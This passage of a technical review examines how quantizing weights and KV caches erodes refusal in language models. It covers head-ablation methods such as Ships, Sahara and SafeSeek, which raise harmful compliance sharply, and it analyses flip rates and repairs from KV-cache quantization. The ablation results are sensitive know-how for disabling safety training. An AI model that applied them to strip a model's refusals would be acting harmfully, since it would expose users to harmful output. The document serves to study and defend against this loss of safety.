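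As with refusals, the comparison should go prompt by prompt. The weight on a harmful word might be 0.02 in one prompt and 0.40 in another, and pairing keeps this variation from hiding a change of 0.03. But prompts that reword the same request aren't independent. Kaya therefore grouped the prompts in SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, by their 120 underlying questions when calculating uncertainty.

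### Testing a thousand heads

Testing each head in a 1,024-head model at the 5% level would produce about 51 significant results even if quantization changed none of the heads. Even a few tests can mislead. In Kaya's study, an 8-bit llama.cpp build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts 2.8 percentage points less often than its 16-bit counterpart (p = 0.027). This was the only one of four llama.cpp comparisons with a p-value below 0.05, and correcting for multiple comparisons raised it to 0.11.

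Kaya used Holm's method. For 1,024 heads, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, the next smallest with 0.05/1,023, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. However, detecting a given change in one head at the strictest threshold takes about three times as many prompts as a single test would. With ten heads selected in advance, it takes only about 1.7 times as many, which is a good reason to identify the heads that refusal depends on before comparing the builds.

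The random builds offer another way to correct for the number of heads:

1. In each build, calculate the average D for every head and divide it by its standard error across prompts.
2. Record the largest loss among all the heads in that build.
3. Count a head in the real build as changed only if its loss exceeds the largest loss in all 19 random builds.

The threshold already allows for the 1,024 chances of finding an extreme value, because every random build had the same number. It also allows for heads that share keys and therefore tend to change together. The reliability of the result depends on how closely the random errors match the real one. Kaya's controls, for example, lost as much likelihood as the real builds or somewhat more, which would tend to make this test stricter.

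The last step is to repeat the test on new prompts. Even if no head has changed, the most negative of 1,024 independent heads will lie about 3.2 standard errors below zero on average. On new prompts, that head's expected change is zero. Researchers should therefore fix the marked tokens, reading positions, heads and main measure before running the second set. Kaya recorded such decisions as dated entries in a private code repository, which is less open than a public registry but still shows which tests were chosen before the data were collected.

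## Finding the attention heads that refusal depends on

When an attention head in a quantized model gives a harmful word less attention, the loss affects refusal only if later layers use what that head copies from the word. Suppose ablating head A lowers the margin of refusal over compliance by 0.1, while ablating head B lowers it by 2. In one quantized model, attention to the harmful word falls by 0.20 in A and 0.01 in B. In another, it falls by 0.02 in A and 0.08 in B. Adding up the losses gives 0.21 for the first model and 0.10 for the second, so the first looks about twice as bad. If each loss is first multiplied by its head's effect on the margin, the totals are 0.04 and 0.16, and the second model looks worse.

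Getting such weights means ablating heads and seeing what happens to refusal. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, did this for all 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7b-chat, and several later studies build on their method or argue with it. (Theirs is a different team from the Zhou and colleagues who tested factual recall in quantized models.)

### Two ways to ablate a head

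The first method multiplies the head's query matrix by a tiny number, such as 0.00001. Every attention score is then almost zero, so the softmax gives every visible token the same weight. In the example about killing a Python process, the weights 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08 would all become 0.25. The head still writes to the residual stream, but its output is based on a plain average of the visible tokens' values. Shrinking the key matrix has the same effect. Zhou, Yu and colleagues call this "undifferentiated attention", though "uniform attention" is a plainer name.

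The other method shrinks the value matrix and leaves the attention weights unchanged. This reduces the head's output to almost nothing, so the effect is similar to setting the output to zero. Uniform attention instead prevents the head from attending to some tokens more than others.

### The Ships score

To find the heads worth ablating, Zhou, Yu and colleagues defined the Safety Head Important Score, or Ships. For a harmful request *q* and a head *h*, it compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the head:

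Ships(q, h) = KL(p(q) ‖ p(q without h))

This score is the same KL divergence as before, but taken over the vocabulary rather than a row of attention weights. It can be computed without generating a reply. The rationale is that safety-trained models word their refusals very consistently and most heads make little difference, so a large change in the probabilities probably means a move towards compliance.

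That inference can fail, because KL divergence doesn't distinguish shifts toward compliance from other changes in the output. Suppose ablating one head swaps the probabilities of two refusing words, from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 1.76, though the model still refuses. Ablating another head raises a complying word from 0.05 to 0.50 and lowers a refusing word from 0.95 to 0.50, but the divergence is only 0.49. Ranking the heads by the drop in the refusal margin would correctly put the second head first.

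The score identified heads that refusal depends on. For each request in three sets of harmful prompts, the researchers ablated the head with the highest score and generated up to 128 tokens. Making attention uniform in that one head, which holds about 0.006% of the parameters, raised the average rate of harmful compliance from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama-2-7b-chat and from 0.27 to 0.55 in Vicuna-7b-v1.5, a less safe model built on the same base model.

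### From one request to a whole set

A head that matters for one request may not matter for others, so Zhou, Yu and colleagues also scored heads on a whole set of prompts. They took the final-layer residual vector for each harmful prompt and stacked these vectors as the rows of a matrix M. Singular value decomposition writes M as UΣVᵀ, and the first few columns of U describe the main ways in which the prompts vary. They then repeated this with a head ablated and measured the principal angles between the two sets of columns:

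Ships(Q, h) = Σᵢ φᵢ, with φᵢ = arccos σᵢ

Here Q is the prompt set and each σᵢ is the cosine of one angle. If each side has only one column, φ is the ordinary angle between two vectors. For (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the angle is arccos 0.8, or 37 degrees. A score of zero means the ablation left the main patterns unchanged.

This version has no direction either. It also has its own blind spot. U has one row per prompt, so if an ablation rotated every prompt's vector in the same way, U would stay the same and the score would be zero, however far the vectors had moved from where the model normally refuses. High scores therefore need checking against behaviour. The researchers checked this by ablating each head separately and generating replies. Only a few heads made much difference, and they were largely the same on two prompt sets. The most important was head 26 in layer 2.

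To find heads that work together, they used a greedy search called Sahara (Safety Attention Head Attribution Algorithm):

1. Score every head on the prompt set and keep the one with the highest score.
2. With that head ablated, score each remaining head and add the best one to the group.
3. Repeat until the group reaches its target size, usually no more than five.

Five rounds of the greedy search take about 5,100 tests, whereas trying every possible group of three heads would take 178 million. Because the score can be computed without generating replies, the search took about 6 GPU hours, compared with an estimated 850 for methods that generate full replies. But a greedy search can miss two heads that compensate for each other, since ablating either one alone changes nothing.

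In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) criticise such searches as unstable and likely to pick out unconnected parts. Their method gives each head and neuron an on/off switch and trains all the switches together by gradient descent, with a penalty that keeps the selected set small. Removing the 3.03% of heads (31 in a 1,024-head model) and 0.79% of neurons that it selected raised harmful compliance from 0.8% to 96.9%, while the model kept 92.1% of its general ability.

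### What the two ablations disagree about

The difference between the two ablations is the most useful result for an attention comparison. This table gives the rise in harmful compliance on two sets of harmful prompts, Malicious Instruct (MI) and JailbreakBench (JBB), averaged over groups of one to five heads.

| Ablation and choice of heads | Llama-2, MI | Llama-2, JBB | Vicuna, MI | Vicuna, JBB |
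|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention, chosen for the whole set | +0.68 | +0.63 | +0.11 | +0.33 |
| Shrunken output, chosen for the whole set | +0.02 | +0.00 | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| Uniform attention, chosen per request | +0.46 | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.33 |
| Shrunken output, chosen per request | +0.22 | +0.30 | +0.15 | +0.10 |

Llama-2 kept refusing when the output of the heads chosen for the whole prompt set was shrunk to almost nothing, but it often complied when the chosen heads spread their attention uniformly. This supports looking at attention patterns. A quantized head also still produces output, and if rounding shifts its attention, it passes on the wrong content rather than none. The result was similar when the start of the response was forced. Llama-2's harmful compliance on one prompt set was 0.35 with all heads intact, 0.40 with shrunken output and 0.68 with uniform attention.

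These results come from heads whose attention was almost completely flat, which is a much bigger disturbance than 4-bit rounding. A milder test would multiply the query matrix by 0.5, which halves every score. In the Python example, the weights would become 0.43, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.16. Testing several factors would show whether refusal weakens gradually or persists until attention is nearly uniform.

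The gap could have another explanation. Many heads attend mostly to an attention sink and so add little content. Uniform attention makes such a head copy from every token, so the model might comply because of this stray content rather than because it has lost information about harm. Shrinking the head's output would change little, which matches the table's results for Llama-2. Flattening most other heads did no damage, so stray content doesn't break refusal in general, but it could still do so in the few heads that refusal depends on.

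The two ablations pick different heads. In Llama-2, their ten highest-scoring heads hardly overlapped. The list of heads that refusal depends on therefore changes with the ablation, and an analyst who uses only one will get weights that suit only one kind of error. Heads found with uniform attention suit a comparison of attention patterns, while those found by shrinking the output may be more relevant to errors in the value matrices. In Vicuna, shrinking the output did slightly more damage than uniform attention on one prompt set, so the Llama-2 result may not hold for other models.

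The effect of ablation also depends on the prompt format. The main tests used a bare query-and-answer layout with no system prompt. With Llama-2's chat template and a short system prompt, harmful compliance was zero before the ablation and a little over 0.3 after it. Anyone choosing heads for a deployed build should therefore use the template the build will run with.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues also put the base model's attention parameters into the safety-trained model, which remained almost as safe. Safety training had apparently changed little in the attention heads that refusal depends on. These heads probably learned to pick out features of a request during pre-training, and later training taught other parts of the model, such as the feed-forward layers, to refuse based on those features.

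### Heads that read and heads that write

A different approach measures what each head writes. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, took each head's output Oₕ at the last prompt token and projected it onto the refusal direction r:

sₕ = |Oₕ · r| / ‖r‖

For each of 50 harmful prompts, they ranked the heads by this score and ablated the top ones by setting their outputs to zero. They tested two Llama and two Qwen chat models and had a judge model label the replies. Ablating a moderate number of heads greatly increased harmful replies in all four. In one example, Llama-3-8B refused a request without ablation but answered it in detail with 50 of its 1,024 heads ablated.

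Removing heads' outputs did serious damage in Huang and colleagues' study, whereas shrinking them had almost no effect on Llama-2 when Zhou, Yu and colleagues chose heads for a whole prompt set. The number of heads probably explains much of the difference, since Huang and colleagues removed dozens and the earlier study changed at most five. Huang and colleagues also chose heads separately for each prompt, which had made shrinking more effective in the earlier study too.

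The absolute value in the formula is a weakness because a head that writes strongly against refusal scores as high as one that writes strongly for it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies a small set of heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, and ablating some of them cut the rate of harmful outputs to below 10%. If quantization weakened such a head, the quantized model would refuse more. Keeping the sign of the projection distinguishes heads that suppress refusal from heads that promote it.

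The heads also differ in location. In Llama-2, Huang and colleagues found that the same few heads ranked near the top for all 50 prompts, including two in layer 12 and two in layer 16. They say the important heads are mostly in the middle and later layers, whereas the head that stood out under uniform attention was in layer 2. *ASGuard* (2025) reports that rerunning Sahara on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found safety-relevant heads in both early and late layers, so their location may depend on the model as well as the method.

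Both lists could be right if some heads detect harm and others turn that signal into a refusal. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, looked for the two roles separately. To find detection heads, they used prompt pairs that differ in one word and measured how much more attention the last prompt token gave to the harmful word than to its replacement. To find refusal heads, they measured how much each head wrote along the refusal direction during the reply. The detection heads were mainly in early and middle layers and the refusal heads in late ones. Zeroing the top detection heads weakened the contribution of the refusal heads, which is evidence that the signal passes from the detection heads to the refusal heads.

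This affects which attention weights to compare. A loss of attention to the harmful word should show up in a detection head. A refusal head may read the signal only after earlier layers have moved it to the template tokens, so for such a head the analyst should mark those tokens instead.

A head's attention share alone is a poor guide to its effect on refusal. In a 2026 study of three models, *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda switched off up to 20 heads chosen for high attention to the system prompt and flipped at most one refusal per model. A head can attend closely to an instruction that the model would have followed anyway, or other heads may supply the same information when it is switched off. Attention share is useful for shortlisting heads, preferably measured as the difference between the two prompts in a pair, but the weight given to each head should come from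 ablation.

### Spreading refusal over more heads

If refusal depends on a few heads, rounding errors in those heads could do disproportionate damage. Huang and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence, though with jailbreaks rather than quantization in mind. They fine-tuned each model on its own replies to 256 harmful instructions while randomly switching off an average of half the heads at each step. To preserve general ability, they also trained on harmless instructions with all heads on.

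After retraining, harmful replies increased much more gradually as the researchers ablated the top-ranked heads. Against four automated jailbreak methods, the original models gave harmful replies 38% to 100% of the time. The retrained models did so at most 8% of the time, except for Qwen2-7B, which gave harmful replies 21% of the time under one method. Scores on seven ability tests fell by no more than 2.5 points. Refusals of harmless requests rose by about 2 points in Llama-2 and fell slightly in the other three models.

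These comparisons are with the original models, so some of the gain may come from the extra safety training rather than from switching off heads. Fine-tuning on the same data with every head on would separate the two effects. Huang and colleagues didn't quantize the retrained models, so it's unknown whether these models would keep more of their refusals at 4 bits.

### When other heads compensate

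Ablation can understate a head's importance because the rest of the model partly compensates for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended this to single heads and found that models compensate imperfectly for the loss of many heads in later layers.

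Compensation also occurs after quantization. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied sentences with two names in which the model has to continue with the name that appeared only once. They measured the difference between the right name's score and the wrong name's. They then took ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve the right name and quantized them to 4 bits, using deliberately crude settings. Those heads' direct contribution to the difference fell by 1.70, but the difference fell by only 0.54, so the rest of the model made up more than two thirds of the loss.

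Part of this compensation came from heads that normally lower the answer's score. When the retrieval heads contribute less, these suppressing heads have less to act on and subtract less. Larger models had less suppression that could be reduced in this way. With better quantization settings, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 0.55 in the 410-million-parameter model to 0.91 in the 12-billion-parameter one, though not steadily in between. If refusal behaves similarly, a small model's tolerance of damaged heads is poor evidence of a large model's tolerance. However, finding a name is a much simpler task than refusing, and Gupta and colleagues quantized only the chosen heads, whereas ordinary quantization also causes rounding errors in the heads that compensate.

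Compensation also means that the head scores measure different things. Projecting a head's output onto the refusal direction measures its direct contribution, such as the 1.70, while ablating the head and measuring the final refusal margin shows the effect that remains after compensation, such as the 0.54. The final margin is the better basis for weights when predicting flips.

A head with no measured effect could still be a backup that matters once rounding has damaged the main head. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) repeats its search after the first round to find such backups. It also replaces each activation with its average on safe requests instead of zero, because zero can be unnatural and cause faults unrelated to safety. The paper studies neurons, but both steps would work for heads.

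### Broken replies

Ablating too many heads garbles the model's replies, which are then easy to miscount as refusals or as compliance. Zhou, Yu and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list, which included ordinary words such as "However" and "responsible". They also counted highly repetitive and very short replies as harmless. Harmful compliance peaked at about three ablated heads and then fell, but the fall came partly from nonsense output rather than restored safety. This method can also overcount compliance, because a garbled reply counts as compliance if it contains no listed phrase and isn't very short or highly repetitive.

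A judge model doesn't remove the problem. As Huang and colleagues ablated more heads in Qwen-7B, the model increasingly apologised and said that it didn't understand the request. Such replies made up 0% of the total with 50 heads ablated, 4% with 100, 36% with 150 and 46% with 200. They are safe in that they contain nothing harmful, but the model hasn't recognised the harm in the request. With around 200 heads ablated, the tested models' output became too short or incoherent to use.

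A third label for broken or confused replies would keep them out of both counts. Running the same ablation on harmless requests also helps, because a head whose removal ruins those replies too is not specific to refusal. The refusal margin does not require judging text, but it is only meaningful while the model's likely first words are still recognisable as refusing or complying.

### Carrying a ranking over to the quantized copy

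Ranking the heads once, in the original model, and reusing that ranking for every build may miss heads that matter in some builds. Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026), in *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift*, tested a similar shortcut on three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, ranking heads by attention to the first token before and after 4-bit quantization. The two rankings had a correlation of at least 0.98, but only 76.5% to 88.5% of the top 10% of heads stayed in the top 10%. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, 8 of the 34 selected heads dropped out.

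The high overall correlation also hid local changes, because it partly reflects large differences between layers, which quantization preserves. Within one late layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.033, so the original order there was no guide to the order in the quantized copy. In both Qwen models, changing the type of text changed which heads were selected even more than quantization did, which is a reason to rank heads on the kind of prompts that the comparison will use.

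Chen and colleagues' result is a good reason to repeat the ablations in the quantized copy instead of assuming that the same heads matter. However, attention to the first token is not an effect on refusal, and they didn't measure whether the changed selection affected the models' performance. If a head matters in the original but not in the copy, a backup head may have taken over its role, or rounding may have destroyed what it contributed. In the second case, weights taken from the copy would hide the damage by giving the head a weight near zero. The weights should therefore come from the effects measured in the original, and the effects measured in the copy can help explain a difference.

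To turn a change in attention into a predicted change in the refusal margin, one can divide each head's effect by the loss of attention that the ablation caused:

predicted change in margin = Σₕ gₕ(A′ₕ − Aₕ), with gₕ = (margin lost under uniform attention) / (attention lost under uniform attention)

Suppose a head gives the harmful word 0.41 of its attention, making its attention uniform reduces this to 0.01, and the margin falls by 2. Then g is 2/0.40, or 5, and a quantized build that lowers the head's attention to the word by 0.08 should lose about 0.4 of margin. This formula is a crude proposal. It assumes that the margin changes linearly with attention, attributes the whole effect to one word although uniform attention changes the weight on every token, and adds up the effects of heads as if none could compensate for another. It also fails when the ablation barely changes attention to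 the word, because the divisor is then close to zero. But it is easy to test, because running the quantized copy on the same prompts gives the actual change in margin.

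## Evidence from quantized KV caches

Rounding the keys in a KV cache directly changes attention. To measure the effect on refusal, Xu and colleagues quantized the caches of eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, keeping every weight at 16 bits. They used 1,894 prompts from five sets: AdvBench (520 harmful requests), HarmBench (320 harmful requests), XSTest (200 unsafe prompts and the 250 safe ones mentioned earlier), IFEval (541 prompts that test whether a model follows formatting instructions) and 63 prompts they wrote themselves. All the models used greedy decoding, and the WildGuard classifier labelled the replies as refusals or compliance.

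Their main measure is the conditional flip rate:

conditional flip rate = refusals that become compliance / all refusals by the original model

Mistral-7B refused 328 of the AdvBench prompts with a 16-bit cache. With a 4-bit cache, it complied with 50 of those prompts (15.2%).

### No bit width was safe for every model

These are the results on AdvBench for six of the models:

| Model | Refused at 16 bits | Flip rate, 4 bits | Flip rate, 3 bits | Flip rate, 2 bits | Perplexity, 16 → 4 bits |
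|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.0% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 6.52 → 44,985 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% | 5.22 → 5.37 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9% | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% | 5.30 → 5.45 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% | 6.86 → 7.50 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% | 6.43 → 7.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% | 7.73 → 7.85 |

Gemma-2-9B kept nearly all its refusals at 3 bits and lost nearly all of them at 2. Xu and colleagues explain such sharp drops with the noise model of refusal margins described earlier. If most of a model's refusals have similar margins, they fail at about the same noise level. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure the margins.

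Mistral-7B is their main example of a loss that does not show up in perplexity, which rose only 1.03-fold. However, its total refusals on AdvBench fell only from 328 to 322, because 44 new refusals nearly offset the 50 that flipped. In Kaya's terms, this is a lot of churn and almost no shift. The 4-bit cache did change more decisions than an 8-bit cache, which flipped only 2.7% of Mistral's refusals, but it changed about as many in each direction. About a tenth of Mixtral-8x7B's refusals also flipped at 4 bits, yet its refusal rate stayed at 72.7%.

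Both models refused far fewer AdvBench prompts at 16 bits than the others did, so their boundary between refusing and complying probably lies near many of these prompts. Consistent with this explanation, adding a system prompt with an instruction to refuse harmful requests lowered Mistral's flip rate at 4 bits from 15.2% to 0.6%.

Qwen-2.5-7B did lose its refusals, but measuring perplexity would have revealed the problem at once. The 4-bit cache also cut the model's pass rate on formatting instructions from 69.5% to 16.6%. With that cache, the model refused only 10.0% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 97.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Xu and colleagues interpret the rise in both kinds of error as a loss of the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But a model without that ability should refuse both at similar rates.

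Some of those replies may have been too garbled to label. Elsewhere in the study, LLaMA-3.1-8B gave long, compliant replies to 16 prompts when only its keys were at 3 bits. When its values were also at 3 bits, the replies became short and garbled, and the WildGuard classifier labelled them as refusals. Human labels for a sample of replies gave almost the same AdvBench flip rate for Qwen (90.5%) as the classifier did, so this doubt applies mainly to the safe prompts.

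Yi-1.5-9B is a smaller but clearer example of a safety loss that barely shows up in perplexity. With its KV cache quantized to 4 bits, the model complied with 26 prompts it had previously refused and refused only about 8 it had previously answered, while perplexity rose by 3%.

### Simulated and real caches

Most of these results come from simulated quantization. The software rounds each key and value, then converts it back to 16 bits for the attention computation. To check the simulation, the researchers stored Qwen's cache in real low-bit formats and ran 19 harmful requests. Real and simulated 8-bit integers flipped the same single refusal, and real 4-bit integers flipped all 19.

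Xu and colleagues also ran Qwen in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, with the cache in two 8-bit floating-point formats. The coarser format flipped 30 of 99 refusals and the finer one flipped 7. They describe the first result as about 150 times worse than simulated 8-bit integers. The two tests used different software and numbers of prompts, but the gap is far too large for that to matter much. Knowing that a cache is 8-bit is therefore not enough to judge its safety.

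The simulation may still round the keys at a different time than some real caches do. It rounds them while the model is processing the prompt, so the error can affect the first token of the reply. Some software uses exact keys for the prompt and rounds them only for storage, which would leave the first token unchanged. This matters for Qwen because all 465 of its flipped replies differed from the original at the first token. In Mistral's 50 flipped replies, the median position of the first difference was the sixth token, and only four replies differed at the first. An attention comparison that covers only the last template token would miss the point where most of Mistral's replies diverge.

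### The layer scan

To find out which layers matter, the researchers quantized the cache of one layer at a time to 3 bits and left the others at 16 bits. They used a deliberately crude quantizer with one scale for the whole layer. Layer 0 is the first layer.

On the researchers' own 63 prompts, quantizing layer 0 of Qwen-2.5-7B flipped 33 of 48 refusals, or 68.8%. The next most damaging layer was the last one, layer 27, which flipped 20.8%. Mistral-7B had no dominant layer. Its worst, layer 3, flipped 34.2%, and 12 of its 32 layers flipped more than 10% each. In Gemma-2-9B, no single layer flipped more than 5.4%.

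The scan was reliable when one layer stood out. On AdvBench, layer 0 was again the worst in Qwen and layer 3 in Mistral. The number of vulnerable layers was less stable. In Yi-1.5-9B, 33 of 48 layers had more than 10% of refusals flipped on the small set of 63 prompts, but none did on AdvBench. Yi had refused only 34 of the 63 prompts, so four flips were enough to put a layer over the threshold. The results also depended on the quantizer. Quantizing layer 27 of Qwen flipped 56.3% of AdvBench refusals when the whole layer shared one scale, but none when each token had its own scale.

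Every later layer depends on the output of layer 0, so damage there can destroy a refusal that the model computes much later. The scan therefore doesn't quite show that safety is concentrated in an early layer, which is how Xu and colleagues describe models like Qwen. Other kinds of cache compression can also do harm in early layers. *When Efficiency Meets Safety* (2026) reports that merging cache entries in shallow layers can disable attention heads and make human-written jailbreaks more successful.

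### Two explanations based on outlier channels

Having found a model's worst layer, the researchers quantized it again with a separate scale for each channel. Their per-channel reduction score, or PCR, is the share of flips that this prevents:

PCR = 1 − (flip rate with one scale per channel) / (flip rate with one scale for the layer)

In layer 0 of Qwen, separate scales reduced the flips from 33 to 15, so the score is 1 − 15/33, or 54.5%.

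*The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, a companion paper by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, attributes the loss of refusals to whether the channels that carry refusal overlap with the outlier channels. In the case it calls "outlier-crushes-safety", ordinary channels carry refusal and the outliers make the shared rounding step too coarse for them, so separate scales should prevent most of the damage. In "outlier-as-safety", the outlier channels themselves carry refusal and the shared step already suits them, so separate scales should help little.

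A formula for the rounding error makes the difference clear. Let R be the widest range of any channel and R_c the range of a channel *c* that carries refusal. Separate scales then remove this share of the squared error in the refusal channels:

1 − (average of R_c²) / R²

Suppose the widest range is 16. If two refusal channels have ranges of 2 and 4, their average squared range is 10, and separate scales remove 1 − 10/256, or 96%, of the error. If their ranges are 14 and 16, the average is 226, and separate scales remove only 12%.

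The evidence favours the first explanation. The researchers assign the second explanation to models that score below 30%, but none of their models scored below 50% in the main test. Even in layer 0 of Qwen, rounding only the outliers, the top 5% of channels by size, flipped 16.1% of AdvBench refusals, while keeping them exact and rounding all the other channels flipped 75.1%. The outliers still matter more than their number suggests, because rounding a random 5% of channels flipped none.

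The comparison of rounding errors along the refusal direction is weaker evidence than it looks. The error along that direction was 8.2 times as large in Qwen's worst layer as in Mistral's, but the total error was also 4.5 times as large, so the share along that direction was less than twice as large. The researchers also don't explain how they projected errors in keys and values onto a direction in the residual stream, whose vectors have more dimensions than keys and values do in these models.

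The other claim is that refusal is 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to noise than the representation as a whole. This follows if the refusal directions carry between a hundredth and a thousandth of the average signal energy per dimension. Xu and colleagues did not measure that range but assumed it because it would explain the gap between perplexity and refusals.

### Keys and values

The most useful experiment for an attention comparison quantized the keys and values separately. The table shows how many AdvBench refusals flipped at 4 bits in the nine main models:

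| Model | Refusals at 16 bits | Keys only | Values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 515 | 475 | 3 | 465 |
| Mistral-7B | 328 | 38 | 29 | 50 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 376 | 41 | 29 | 47 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 478 | 23 | 9 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 488 | 18 | 5 | 18 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 504 | 11 | 17 | 24 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 484 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 510 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 515 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

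Xu and colleagues conclude that keys alone accounted for 76–102% of the damage in eight of the nine models. They divided the number of flips with only keys quantized by the number with both keys and values quantized, such as 38/50 for Mistral-7B and 475/465 for Qwen. But three of the eight models had four flips or fewer, and the ratio for Mistral-Small-24B has a denominator of zero. The shares for keys and values also don't add up to 100%. In Mistral-7B, quantizing only the values produced 58% as many flips as quantizing both, perhaps because many of the model's refusals were close enough to the boundary for either kind of error to flip them.

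The result for Qwen is clear, and those for Yi and DeepSeek are in the same direction. But they don't show that refusal is inherently more sensitive to errors in keys than to errors in values, because at the same bit width the mean squared error in the keys was 4 to 87 times that in the values.

The experiment shows that attention patterns are involved, even though it didn't measure them. A model uses its keys only to compute attention scores, so if only the keys are rounded, every change in its behaviour must begin with a change in some attention weight. The 475 flips in Qwen therefore show that altered attention can eliminate refusals on a large scale.

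These results don't show which tokens lost attention. The harmful word may have lost some, but so may the template tokens or any other part of the prompt. In Qwen, the damage to attention seems likely to be general, because perplexity on ordinary text also rose sharply. The same happened when Li and colleagues cut only the keys to 4 bits. Keys may not matter most when the weights are quantized, however. In the factual recall tests described earlier, rounding the value matrices did more harm.

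### Choosing layers by attention

If changes in attention cause the lost refusals, attention might also be expected to show which layers to protect. Xu and colleagues tried this on four models. They kept two layers at 16 bits, picked either by attention or simply as the first two, and compared the results with a finer quantizer that uses one scale for every 64 channels. These are the AdvBench flip rates, with the layers that attention picked in brackets:

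| Model | No protection | Layers 0 and 1 | Picked by attention | One scale per 64 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 88.9% (5, 22) | 88.2% |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 15.2% | 10.4% | 9.8% (1, 2) | 7.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 4 bits | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.5% (2, 18) | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | 92.0% | 79.2% | 80.8% (1, 2) | 2.7% |

Choosing layers by attention was never the best strategy, and in Qwen it barely helped. It did not select layer 0, and protecting that layer alone would have cut the flip rate to 5.4%. The other three models provide much less evidence against using attention. In LLaMA, the strategies differed by a few flips out of 484. In Mistral, protecting the layers chosen by attention worked slightly better than protecting the first two layers and led to eight more flips than the best strategy. In Gemma, the choice of layers hardly mattered, because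 protecting two layers left the other 40 at 2 bits.

Xu and colleagues also don't define the rule for selecting layers by attention, either in the main text or in the appendices. One appendix table has a heading that describes a comparison of causal and attention-based selection, but all twelve sets of layers in it came from ablation. The rule might have ranked layers by how concentrated their attention was, for example, or by how much they attended to particular tokens. If it used only the original model, it used no information about rounding error.

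The experiment is therefore evidence against using an unspecified kind of attention to choose whole layers. It didn't compare each head's original and quantized attention weights on marked tokens. Such a comparison should at least detect the fault in Qwen. The queries in layer 0 are exact, so any change in that layer's attention weights must come from its rounded keys.

Finding the source of the fault would be harder. When the whole cache is quantized, the later layers receive damaged inputs from layer 0, and their attention may change even more than layer 0's. Ranking layers by the size of the change could then pick the wrong ones again. Quantizing one layer at a time while measuring attention, as Li and colleagues did on mathematics prompts, would avoid this problem.

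Ranking layers by their effect on refusal wasn't enough either. The two worst layers in Qwen's scan were 0 and 27, but protecting them left a flip rate of 22.9% on the 63-prompt set, against 10.4% for layers 0 and 1. The researchers found the better pair by trying several combinations. Protecting more layers could also raise the flip rate. On AdvBench, it was 0.6% with layers 0 to 2 protected and 5.8% with layers 0 to 3. The researchers suggest that a quantized layer works worse after an exact layer than after a similarly degraded one, but didn't test this.

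### Repairs and the rule for choosing them

Several changes to the cache restored most refusals without retraining. Using one scale per 64 channels cut DeepSeek-7B's flip rate at 3 bits from 51.6% to 7.6%, and takes about 3% more memory than the basic quantizer. Keeping Qwen's first two layers unquantized takes 7% more memory.

KIVI, an existing quantizer that gives each key channel its own scale, cut Qwen's flip rate at 4 bits from 90.3% to 13.8%. Using one scale per 64 channels had hardly helped Qwen, probably because an outlier channel still coarsens the rounding of the other 63. These results again suggest that ordinary channels carry much of the information behind Qwen's refusals.

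Rotating the keys and values before rounding spreads the outliers over many channels. At 2 bits, this eliminated Gemma's flips but raised Qwen's flip rate from 80.2% to 92.4%. Xu and colleagues interpret Qwen's result as support for "outlier-as-safety", although the same rotation lowered Qwen's rate at 4 bits. The safety system prompt that helped Mistral raised the flip rate at 2 bits in four of the nine main models.

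To choose a repair, the researchers propose a rule based on the PCR score and the number of vulnerable layers:

- **Below 30%:** keep the worst layers exact.
- **From 30% to 70%:** use one scale per 64 channels and keep at least one layer exact.
- **Above 70%:** use one scale per 64 channels, and also keep some layers exact if many are vulnerable.

The paper reports that the score predicted the right kind of repair for all nine main models, but the repairs it prescribes don't always follow the rule. Qwen, Yi-1.5-9B and Phi-3.5-mini all scored between 50% and 56%, but Qwen and Phi got exact layers without the finer scales, while Yi got the finer scales without an exact layer.

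The score can also change with the prompts. On AdvBench, separate scales reduced the flips in layer 0 of Qwen from 427 to 110, which gives a score of 74.2% instead of 54.5%. Only two layers flipped more than 20% of refusals there, so the only repair under the rule would be to use one scale per 64 channels, which left Qwen's flip rate at 88.2%.

The standard calibration set has only 20 prompts, which makes such changes more likely. When the researchers drew many sets of 20 from AdvBench, the middle 90% of Mistral's scores ran from 0% to 100%. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, more than half of the sets produced no flips with the shared scale, which leaves the score undefined. They recommend using more prompts when the range of likely scores crosses one of the rule's thresholds.

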